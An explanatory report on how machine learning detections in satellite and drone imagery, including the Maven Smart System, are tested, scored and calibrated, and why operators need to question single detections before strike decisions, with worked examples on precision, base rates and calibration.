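# Checking and questioning opaque machine learning outputs before military decisions

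## What an image detection is and what must be checked before acting on it

Armed forces collect far more imagery than their analysts can look at. In 2022, one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day's pictures from the satellites of one company, Maxar, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Militaries therefore use machine learning models to mark vehicles, ships, buildings and people in satellite pictures and drone video. Staff use the marks to decide where to look and sometimes what to strike.

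A detection is a model's output indicating that an object of a named class is at a given place in an image. It usually appears as a box with a label and a score. The operator is the analyst, targeting officer or commander who must decide whether to act on the detection.

The models are opaque, meaning that people can see their inputs and outputs but cannot tell from their internal workings why they produced a particular output. An operator who doubts a detection therefore has to rely on checks from outside the model: its test record, its scores, warnings about unfamiliar images, explanation software, other sensors and records, answers from language models, and review by colleagues. The value of each check depends on what a detection is evidence of, which is easiest to see by following one detection from the sensor to the strike order.

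### From the sensor to the box on the screen

The US military does not publish the designs of its detectors, but civilian researchers publish systems with the same basic stages. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) describe a ship detector built to run aboard a satellite. They trained it on 68 Maxar scenes of harbours, canals and busy coasts, in which an expert had marked vessels of 43 classes.

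An average scene in that collection has 290 million pixels, too many for the network to process at once, so software first cuts it into tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each pixel covers 30 to 70 centimetres of ground, so a car 4.5 metres long spans only 6 to 15 pixels.

Each tile then goes through a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled examples. Detectors of this type compute a possible box and class scores at a great many positions across the tile. One ship therefore produces several overlapping candidates, and most positions produce candidates with scores close to zero. Two filters reduce the pile:

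- The threshold removes every candidate whose score falls below a chosen number. Goudemant and colleagues use 0.30 for normal operation.
- Duplicate removal, which engineers call non-maximum suppression, compares the boxes that remain. Where two overlap too much, the software keeps the one with the higher score. It measures overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. *VehAnchor* (2026), a method that uses vehicles to work out the scale of aerial pictures, sets the limit at 0.45.

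Both filters have effects that an operator may notice. The ship detector removes duplicates separately for each class, so one vessel can end up with two boxes and two different labels when its scores for two types are close. Objects on the border between tiles are also a problem, so *VehAnchor* overlaps its tiles by a quarter and merges the results. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) notes that as a drone descends, objects grow in the picture until they no longer fit inside a fixed tile. Some newer detectors, such as the one in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), need no duplicate removal because they are trained to output a single box per object. The same paper reports that under the training method common in earlier models of the same family, the smallest objects could contribute nothing to training. A lack of detections in part of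 an image is therefore weak evidence that nothing small is there.

A model may process each frame of a video as a separate still, so it can find an object in one frame and lose it in the next. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, described this problem in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). When the project sent its first algorithms to a US base in Somalia, the boxes marking objects flickered on and off. The team also had to choose whether to mark a person with an outline box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon the person was carrying.

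### Thresholds, false alarms and misses

Suppose an image contains ten trucks. At a threshold of 0.30, the software shows nine boxes, eight on trucks and one on a shed. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, here 8 out of 9, or 89%. Recall is the share of real objects that the model detects, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. If someone lowers the threshold to 0.10, four more boxes appear, one on a ninth truck and three on shipping containers. Recall rises to 90%, and precision drops to 9 out of 13, or 69%. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect, with fewer false alarms and more missed objects.

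Goudemant and colleagues tested their model on images containing 1,596 vessels. Tile borders cut some vessels in two, so there were 1,649 boxes to find. The researchers counted a detection as correct if its overlap with the expert's box was at least 0.5, whatever type of vessel the label named. They then compressed the model to fit the satellite's processor by rounding its numbers, and tested it again.

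| Ship detector at threshold 0.30 | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,382 | 267 | 236 | 85% | 84% |
| Compressed model | 1,255 | 394 | 198 | 86% | 76% |

The model detected 127 fewer vessels after compression, largely because it gave lower scores to ships it had found before, and more of them fell below the unchanged threshold. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.10, the share of vessels lost fell from 24% to 17%, but false alarms rose from 17% to 28% of the image data they planned to transmit.

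The balance between precision and recall changed little between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, and the researchers concluded that the choice depends mostly on which error is more acceptable for the mission. They preferred false alarms to missed ships, because nobody on the ground can find a ship in data the satellite never transmitted. A unit hunting for missile launchers might make the same choice. But a threshold that suits a search is poorly suited to a strike decision, where a false alarm may kill people, and an operator who does not know the threshold cannot tell how much weight to give a detection. The operator also cannot read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the detection is correct unless someone has checked that the scores match how often detections are right.

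Precision also depends on how much empty area the model processes. The ship dataset includes every tile with a vessel but only 30% of the empty ones. A whole scene contains many more empty tiles, each of which can produce a false alarm, so the same model at the same threshold would have lower precision there than the 85% in the table.

### Why the network is opaque

Anyone with a copy of a network can print out all its weights, but even repeating its whole calculation by hand would not explain why it produced a particular box and score. YOLO11n, a very small detector in a widely used family, has 2.6 million weights and performs about 6.5 billion arithmetic operations on each image, according to Jocher and colleagues. At one operation per second, a person would take about two hundred years to reproduce the result for one image.

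The weights are hard to interpret because training sets them by adjusting them a little at a time to reduce errors on labelled examples, until the outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes a rule that a truck has a cab and a flat bed. The information that distinguishes trucks from everything else is spread across a great many weights, which the network also uses for sheds and empty road. A person reading the weights therefore can't tell whether the network is using the vehicle's shape, its shadow, or the kind of track on which trucks stood in the training pictures.

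Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses "black box" to mean a system where the inputs and outputs are known but the process between them is not visible. An image detector fits this definition. Engineers may know its training data, design and error rates in detail, but they lack an explanation of why it drew a particular box on the screen.

### From the box to the strike: the Maven Smart System

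The best-documented military setting for such boxes is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for displaying AI detections and planning strikes. Project Maven began in 2017 to run computer vision over drone video. Google was an early supplier but declined to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data analysis company, later built the platform. "Maven" can mean either the wider programme, which includes the detection models, or the platform, which displays their output along with much other information.

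US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to the platform in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents all feed one map. When a model finds a possible target in an image, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and a person reviews the label and confirms or rejects it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user can then select the detection, compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the effect, all in the same program.

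Staff are supposed to do a good deal of work between the yellow box and the order to strike. Palantir says users move a target record across a board, column by column, through the approval stages their organisation requires, attaching intelligence as they go. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in exercises, sets out the sequence. Analysts review the images the software has highlighted. Staff identify and locate possible targets, narrow them down to the lawful and valid ones, rank them and assign them to firing units. The chain of command then approves the strike.

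By Probasco's account, about twenty people did this work as fast as more than two thousand had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Split evenly among twenty people, that would leave 72 seconds per decision. Manson told Hendrix that the people building the system counted six points in their decision cycle where a human took part. By her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing the human at three of those points and reducing the human's role to supervision at another. The commander kept the final decision to strike.

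US forces used the system on a new scale in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before the system existed. In the first 38 days they struck more than 13,000, an average of about one every four minutes, according to White House figures cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

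The number of those targets that began as image detections is not public. Central Command has acknowledged using a variety of AI tools but has not named Maven, and some of the targets will have been on lists drawn up before the war. Language models also now speed up the steps that follow image detection, as Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The figures show how fast people had to approve strikes, but not how accurate the detections were.

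### The four claims behind a strike

A decision to strike something that a model has marked rests on four separate claims:

1. An object of this class is at this place.
2. The information is current.
3. The object or site has a military status.
4. Attacking it is lawful and wise.

The detector provides evidence only for the first claim, which covers both whether a vessel is present and what type it is. The same model can be much better at one of these than at the other. The original ship model found 84% of the vessels in its test, but it misclassified the type of one in seven of those it found.

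The second claim covers both the age of the image and the age of everything else the operator consults. On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. The building had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show that it had long been a school, according to the preliminary military assessment that Klare reports. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. AI's role is disputed. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. Other media reports have cited over-reliance on AI along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. On either account, a perfect building detector would not have prevented the strike, because it would have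 correctly detected a building.

Military status is the claim that people most easily assume from a detection. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, a Maven algorithm detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book for the algorithm's role, reports that the US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If the survivor's account is right, the model still detected a vehicle correctly, but somebody wrongly inferred that its occupants were fighters.

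The size of that inference depends on the class. A warship is military by its nature, so a correct label of "destroyer" mostly settles the third claim, leaving the question of whose destroyer it is. "Truck", "building" and "person" leave the claim almost entirely open. A label can also make people seem military without establishing that they are. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a critical account by a group that records civilian casualties, describes a fictional strike in which software labels four figures loading crates as military-aged males, based on their size and gait. The analyst reads this label, which describes only age and sex, as a description of an enemy and concludes that the crates hold material linked to recent attacks.

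The last claim depends on facts that the box does not show. Wood gives the example of a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but takes no account of the civilians nearby. The system would be good at its task, but the law of war could still forbid the strike because the expected harm to those civilians may be too great for the military gain. Whether a strike is wise is a separate question. By July 2026 the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but O'Connor notes that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region four months later.

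Because the claims are separate, the second, third or fourth can be wrong even when the detection is flawless. Better precision and recall will not remove such mistakes, and a higher score on the box is not evidence against them. They may even become more frequent if a better detector gives the same number of people more objects to review.

### Validating a system and interrogating one output

Two different activities go by the name of checking. Validation establishes by tests that a system is good enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Interrogation is the questioning of one particular output: why the model gave it, what would change it, what else supports it. (The human "validation" of AI labels in CSIS's description of Maven is a review of single outputs, and so belongs with interrogation.)

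The ship detector shows why neither can replace the other. In validation at the 0.30 threshold, 236 of its 1,618 boxes were false alarms. That result helps a navy decide whether to use the model and for which tasks, but it doesn't show whether a particular box is a false alarm. An operator looking at one box knows only that about one in seven such boxes is wrong. Even that estimate holds only if today's images resemble the test images, and conditions do change. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and went back to the developers to improve it.

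Wood holds that trust does not require transparency. An opaque system that has worked as intended across a wide range of test conditions has earned trust in its capability and reliability, and people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. This argument seems right about the decision to adopt a system, but it is less convincing about a single strike. An officer can ask a human analyst what in the picture suggested a launcher and check the answer, and a record of good calls does not remove the need to ask when the next call could kill people. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force draws a similar lesson from Iran in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, which is that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation.

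Operators can rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it even though the machine's record justifies relying on it (algorithm aversion).

Both definitions refer to the machine's actual record, so we cannot identify either error from behaviour alone. Special operators in Somalia made a defensible choice when they disconnected Maven's first algorithms, although it looks like aversion. Even after the software had begun to prove useful there, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. The same review quotes an officer who agreed with a later version in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." This looks like automation bias, but whether it was depends on how often the detections he accepted were right in the conditions he was working in.

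## What past test results say about a new detection

Test reports seldom show directly how often a model's detections will be right under current conditions. They usually give recall and some measure of false alarms, which the operator has to combine with an estimate of how common the object is to work this out.

### From recall to precision

Suppose a model examines 10,000 vehicles, 50 of which are missile launchers. In tests, the model marked 90% of launchers, which is its recall. It also wrongly marked 2% of other vehicles as launchers, which is its false-alarm rate. At these rates, it would mark 45 of the 50 launchers and 199 of the 9,950 other vehicles. Only 45 of the 244 marked vehicles would be launchers, so its precision would be 18%.

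The general formula uses the base rate, meaning the share of launchers among all the vehicles the model examines:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With the same detector and the same test results, precision changes a great deal with the number of launchers:

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct detections | False detections | Precision |
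|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |

An operator who takes the test report's "90%" as the chance that a box is right would be far off in the first row and roughly right in the last.

The same sum is easier to do in odds. Recall divided by the false-alarm rate is 90 ÷ 2, or 45, so a detection multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 45. With 50 launchers the odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 45 to 199. That is a large increase, and the box is still probably wrong. (A second source can multiply the odds again, provided its errors have different causes.)

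When the object is rare, better recall barely raises precision. Perfect recall would raise precision in the first row only from 18% to 20%. To reach 90% precision, the model would have to mark no more than five of the 9,950 other vehicles, a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, or one-fortieth of the rate in the test.

The base rate can also fall during a campaign. If there are 1,000 launchers at the start and air strikes destroy all but 50, precision drops from 83% to 20%, even though the model hasn't changed. Crews would then be wrong to trust the model as much as they rightly did in the first week.

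Operators rarely know the base rate, but they can calculate precision using a low and a high estimate. If intelligence puts the number of launchers between 100 and 300, precision is between 31% and 58%. Even 31% would justify sending a drone for a closer look, but 58% would still be too low to justify a strike on the detection alone. The estimate should also be specific to the location. Launchers are more common inside a missile base than on a motorway, but so are cranes, fuel trucks and decoys, which may also raise the false-alarm rate.

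A real detector can put a box on a roof or a rock as well as on a vehicle, so testers often count false alarms by area. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. If each square kilometre held one real target and Maven found every one, one detection in eleven would be correct.

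### When the images change

All of this assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in use as in the tests. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains why they may not be. Engineers normally test a model on part of the original data that they kept out of training, then assume that future data will be similar. If the data differ, the model still produces an output, which may be confidently wrong. Most deployed models also stop learning once training ends, so they do not adjust to new surroundings.

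Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it processes in use. Project Maven ran into several kinds. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms which had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, they failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so the algorithms were useless for judging whether a strike had worked. Detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%.

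The sensor can affect detection as much as the scenery does. Some of the Navy's drone boats have only one camera, and according to Manson, a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Viewing angle matters too, because a truck's outline from directly above is very different from its outline from the side.

Enemies are a harder problem than weather because they can look for the conditions in which a model fails. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) writes that models trained on a fixed dataset risk going out of date quickly as adversaries modify equipment and use deception. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces US intelligence from imagery and maps, adds that the problem is worst in targeting. An analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, but a targeting officer may need to know whether it is a T-72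 or a T-90. Classification rules often prevent the developers who could retrain the model from getting the images they need.

Retraining can restore much of a model's lost performance. For Ukraine, the Americans collected more satellite pictures, including images of Russian tanks lined up on the way to Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight, as Bateman and Manson discuss. Scores recovered, but only after a delay in the opening phase of the war. Retraining also produces a new model, so the old test results no longer apply. For example, a model retrained on images of tanks lined up on a road still needs to be tested on tanks parked under trees.

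An overall accuracy figure can hide failures that are concentrated in particular conditions. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives the example of an operator who hears that her system is 90% accurate. It may fail in 10% of all tests but in 100% of those with poor visibility, as would happen if one test in ten took place in fog and the system got every other test right. The system would then be worthless on a foggy day, and she couldn't tell that from the overall figure. She needs the results for fog, and if nobody tested in fog, she has no test record for that day's images.

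Even specialists lack good general answers about how well target detectors perform in the real world when the data changes. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who both work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, list this among the questions that still need research.

### The public figures for Maven

The earliest figures come from a trial in the Middle East in late 2017. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building in drone video about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and around 80% just over a week in, after a handful of updates.

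The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report on its use by the 18th Airborne Corps. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives the 60% figure for tanks in good weather and 30% for snow.

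The two 60% results were measured seven years apart with different sensors, objects and conditions, so they don't show that Maven made no progress. An operator also can't put either number into the formula, because "correct about 60% of the time" could mean that Maven found 60% of the tanks, that 60% of its boxes were right, or that it chose the right label for 60% of the objects it examined. The first is recall, which doesn't measure false alarms. The second is precision, but it applies only to the mix of tanks and other objects in that test.

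These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and no comparable figure for a later version is public. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's detections as highly accurate. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but the public measures it cites concern speed and staffing. Manson reports that the military showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but she told The Wire China that accuracy on ships was still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous collection effort.

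Pierson is much more favourable. She considers the technology mature, blames institutions for its slow adoption, and complains that agencies often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts. Her complaint has some merit. The Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance, and people miss things too. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. An operator deciding whether to use a detector should therefore compare it with the analysts who would otherwise do the work, using the same images and allowing the same amount of time. A good result is a reason to use the detector, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the precision of a particular box.

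### How many tests a rare error needs

Developers may report that a model made no errors in a test. This result is more reassuring the more trials the test included. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of getting through 300 trials without an error is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So after 300 trials without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. When a test produces no errors, statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three. A single error in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

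In the launcher example, precision of 90% required a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. To demonstrate that rate, testers would need about 6,000 ordinary vehicles in a row without a false alarm. If each of the 13,000 early strikes in the Iran war had been based on one output, an error rate of 1% would have meant 130 mistakes.

The trials must also be independent. Three hundred video frames of the same parked truck are closer to one trial than to 300. Each combination of conditions also needs its own trials. Three terrains, four seasons and two sensors make 24 combinations, so 300 trials for each would total 7,200. There may not be enough pictures of rare enemy equipment in snow to do this.

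Civilian tests have the same limit. The satellite ship detector's test set had 1,596 vessels across 43 classes, an average of about 37 per class. If a model found 31 of 37 vessels in one class, its measured recall would be 84%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 92%.

Small error rates also add up when a decision depends on many outputs. Stadelmann and his co-authors describe an inspection system that is right on 95% of single images but needs up to 30 images to cover one large item. With 30 images, the chance of at least one error is 78.5%. This assumes that errors are independent, and the chance would be lower if one cause, such as glare, spoiled several images together. False alarms add up similarly across the tiles of a large scene.

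### Testing the operator and the model together

For a strike decision, the combined error rate of the person and the model matters most. Suppose an analyst reviews the 244 launcher detections, keeps 90% of the correct ones and rejects 80% of the false ones. About 40 correct and 40 false detections remain, so precision rises from 18% to 50%. If the analyst accepts every detection, precision stays at 18%.

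Testers cannot work out the analyst's two percentages from how well she does on ordinary images. The false alarms that reach her are the vehicles that the model rated most like launchers, and they may fool her too. She also sees them with a label already attached, which can affect her judgement, an effect that experiments on operators have examined. According to the Brookings commentary, results for each member of a human-machine team do not carry over to the team, and a more accurate machine does not always make a better team. The 2024 figures, for example, cover Maven and the analysts separately, and there is no public figure for analysts working with Maven's boxes in front of them.

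Team tests take a lot of work, because somebody has to record by hand what people do, across enough users and scenarios to be representative. They also need a different measure of success, because technical measures of a model may not correlate directly with performance in operations (CNAS, 2025). For a detector, a useful team test would count the launchers and the ordinary vehicles that ended up on the approved target list, and time each decision.

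### What operators get to read

An operator normally meets the test record as a document. A full test report is long and written for the officials who approve the system. A model card is a shorter summary in which developers state what the model is for, what data they used, how it performed on different groups of images, and which uses they advise against. To judge a detection from either, an operator needs at least:

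- the model version and threshold in the test, and whether both match the system now in use;
- recall and false alarms for the relevant class, broken down by terrain, season, weather and sensor;
- the number of independent examples behind each result;
- the uses and conditions that the testers excluded or never tried.

A stated limit such as "not tested on images with snow cover" may be the most useful line in a model card, since it shows when to disregard the other test results. Pierson reports that US forces and intelligence agencies still have little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty, so even an operator with a good model card may have no agreed way to use it. According to DefenseScoop (2024), NGA did begin a pilot that year to accredit computer vision models to a common standard, and its director said the pilot would also identify areas for improvement.

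### The state of US testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which checks whether they work when troops use them under realistic conditions. A *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. However, the responsible office concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components are difficult to test comprehensively and that the methods are still emerging.

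The Pentagon has fewer people to apply the rules than when it wrote them. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work. The Brennan Center puts the loss at half the staff. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some of the remaining staff now cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. The GAO also warned that faster fielding could outpace independent testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

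These findings make it less safe for an operator to assume that an independent tester has examined the current version of Maven's detectors, though they concern weapons in general and do not show that anyone skipped testing the detectors. An earlier GAO review, covered in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), found that Pentagon-wide test policies did not fully follow leading practices such as repeated testing and regular feedback from users. These two practices matter especially for models that developers retrain often.

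Pierson would prioritize fielding. She wants the Pentagon to approve computer vision as a continually changing system, with retraining and performance monitoring included in the approval, and to build shared facilities for testing models across sensors. This could give operators more recent test results than a single test before deployment, but only if people later establish what was there for a sample of detections, including those that analysts rejected. That is often difficult after a strike, and a unit that never learns what it hit cannot add the result to the record.

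## Confidence scores and warnings about unfamiliar images

A test record describes a model's detections as a group. The confidence score beside each box seems to give the probability that one particular detection is correct, and an operator will naturally read 0.9 as a 90% chance. Some scores can be read this way on images like those in the tests, and engineers can adjust many others to match more closely how often the detections are correct. Reading scores as probabilities is much less reliable when the images change, so engineers also build software that warns when an image is unlike the training data.

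### Where the score comes from

The last layer of a detector computes a raw number, the logit, for each candidate box and class. A logit can have any size, positive or negative. A fixed formula, the sigmoid, turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 into a score of 0.50, a logit of 2.2 into 0.90 and a logit of 4.6 into 0.99. It converts any number into a value between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, so any connection between the score and the model's accuracy has to come from training.

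A model's confidence score is only loosely related to the chance that its answer is right. For each labelled example, the training software calculates a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the score the model gave the right answer. The penalty is 0.105 for a score of 0.90 and 0.010 for a score of 0.99. Once a model labels almost every training picture correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by raising the scores. The model makes more mistakes on new pictures than on the ones it trained on, but its scores stay high.

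*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) offered this as an explanation for why the networks of 2017 gave less reliable probabilities than those of a decade earlier, even though they were more accurate. In one training run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. Of all outputs with a score of 0.8, 80% should be correct, and the same should hold for every other score. In symbols:

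P(output is correct | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Few boxes share exactly the same score, so testers sort them into bands and compare the average score in each band with the share of boxes that are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each band weighted by its number of boxes:

ECE = sum over all bands of (boxes in band ÷ all boxes) × |share correct − average score|

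Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented boxes with the labels "truck" and "launcher":

| Score band | Boxes | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The largest gap is in the top band, where operators are most likely to act. Boxes in that band have scores of about 0.95, but one in four is wrong.

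Even the figure for one band can hide differences between labels. If the top band held 100 boxes labeled "truck", 95 of them correct, and 100 labeled "launcher", 55 of them correct, its overall accuracy would be 75%. An officer looking at a launcher box needs the 55% figure. Because that figure comes from only 100 boxes, the true share could plausibly be between 45% and 64%.

A low ECE can also come from boxes that nobody would look at. *RiO-DETRv2* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.046 for a detector that works on overhead imagery. The calculation included all 300 candidate boxes for each of 11,738 images, about 3.5 million in total, and only about 3% of them matched a real object. A model that gave every box a score of 0.03 would have been useless, yet its ECE would have been near zero. The measure is fair for comparing ways of scoring the same set of candidates, as the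 paper does, but an operator needs to know the calibration error among boxes above the display threshold.

### Correcting the scores

Engineers can correct scores without retraining the model. The simplest method is temperature scaling, introduced by Guo and colleagues, which divides every logit by a single number called the temperature, T. To choose T, engineers run the model on labelled images it did not train on and find the value that makes the right answers most probable overall. A T above 1 makes extreme scores more moderate. On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The class with the highest score stays the same, so the corrected model makes the same labelling mistakes.

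For the detector in the table, a T of about 2.7 would lower 0.95 to 0.75, as it should. It would also raise 0.40 to 0.46, although only 35% of those boxes were correct. Platt scaling avoids this problem by multiplying the logit by one number and adding another. Multiplying by 0.5 and adding −0.3 changes the four average scores to 0.38, 0.48, 0.60 and 0.76, all within about five points of the observed shares. Isotonic regression is more flexible, and fits a rising step function that converts raw scores into corrected ones.

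Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, adapted both methods to detectors and improved the calibration of all 14 they tried. On photographs of everyday objects, isotonic regression reduced one detector's calibration error from 12.8 to 1.3 points. But when they fitted the correction on a different collection of everyday photographs, the error rose to 14.2, worse than with no correction. A correction fitted on desert imagery could likewise worsen calibration in a jungle.

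### Boxes in the wrong place and objects without a box

A detector can label an object correctly but put its box in the wrong position. At the usual required overlap of 0.5, a box of exactly the right size can be off by a third of its length and still pass, which is 4 metres for a launcher 12 metres long. At a required overlap of 0.75, it can be off by at most a seventh of its length, or 1.7 metres. Hu and colleagues' detector found about 91% of objects at the 0.5 threshold and about 72% at 0.75. Roughly one object in five therefore had a box that was good enough to draw an analyst's attention but a poor guide to the object's exact position.

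One score cannot easily convey both how likely a box is to be right and how well it overlaps the true one. When Kuzucu and colleagues corrected a detector's scores to match the chance that a box was right, the error on that measure fell to 0.9 points, but the error on a measure that also takes overlap into account rose from 13.2 to 16.3. They prefer a score that predicts the overlap. A score of 0.7 would then mean an expected overlap of about 0.7 with the true box, whereas on most other systems it is supposed to mean a 70% chance that the box is right. An operator has to know which meaning the developers chose.

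Scores that are well calibrated on average can also be far off for single boxes. The best-calibrated model in the same comparison found 77% of objects. 90% of its boxes were right, and the average overlap was 81%. Even after correction, its score differed from the true overlap by an average of 19 points. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that calibration error varied with the size of the box and grew towards the edge of the image. Software that cuts satellite scenes into tiles creates many more edges, so testers should check boxes near tile edges separately.

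Detectors give no confidence score to an object they miss. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* that standard detectors do not estimate the chance that an area without boxes is empty. They tried to derive this estimate from two well-known detectors by treating the scores at neighbouring positions as independent, but its calibration error was 0.99, where 1 is the worst possible value. For example, if each of 1,000 pixels has a 99% chance of being clear, treating them as independent and multiplying the chances gives 0.004% for the whole patch. But neighbouring pixels usually show the same thing, so the patch may well be empty.

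Riedlinger and colleagues built a model that estimates how densely objects lie across an image and uses this to calculate the chance that a chosen rectangle is empty. On drone pictures of Chinese cities, its calibration error was between 0.08 and 0.23, depending on the size of the rectangle. That is a big improvement but still too coarse to decide whether a compound contains civilians. The model was also worse than an established detector at finding objects. On street scenes, its versions scored 49% to 55% on the usual accuracy measure, while the detector scored 59%.

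### Scores when the images change

Calibration worsens under distribution shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration declined as the data moved away from the training set. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network trained and calibrated on two collections of digits had an ECE of 1.5% on those collections and 16.2% on a third.

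A detector in new surroundings may give high scores to wrong boxes or low scores to right ones. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that this error can vary by class, object size and region of the image. An operator therefore can't correct the scores with a fixed rule, such as subtracting 0.2 from every score in snow.

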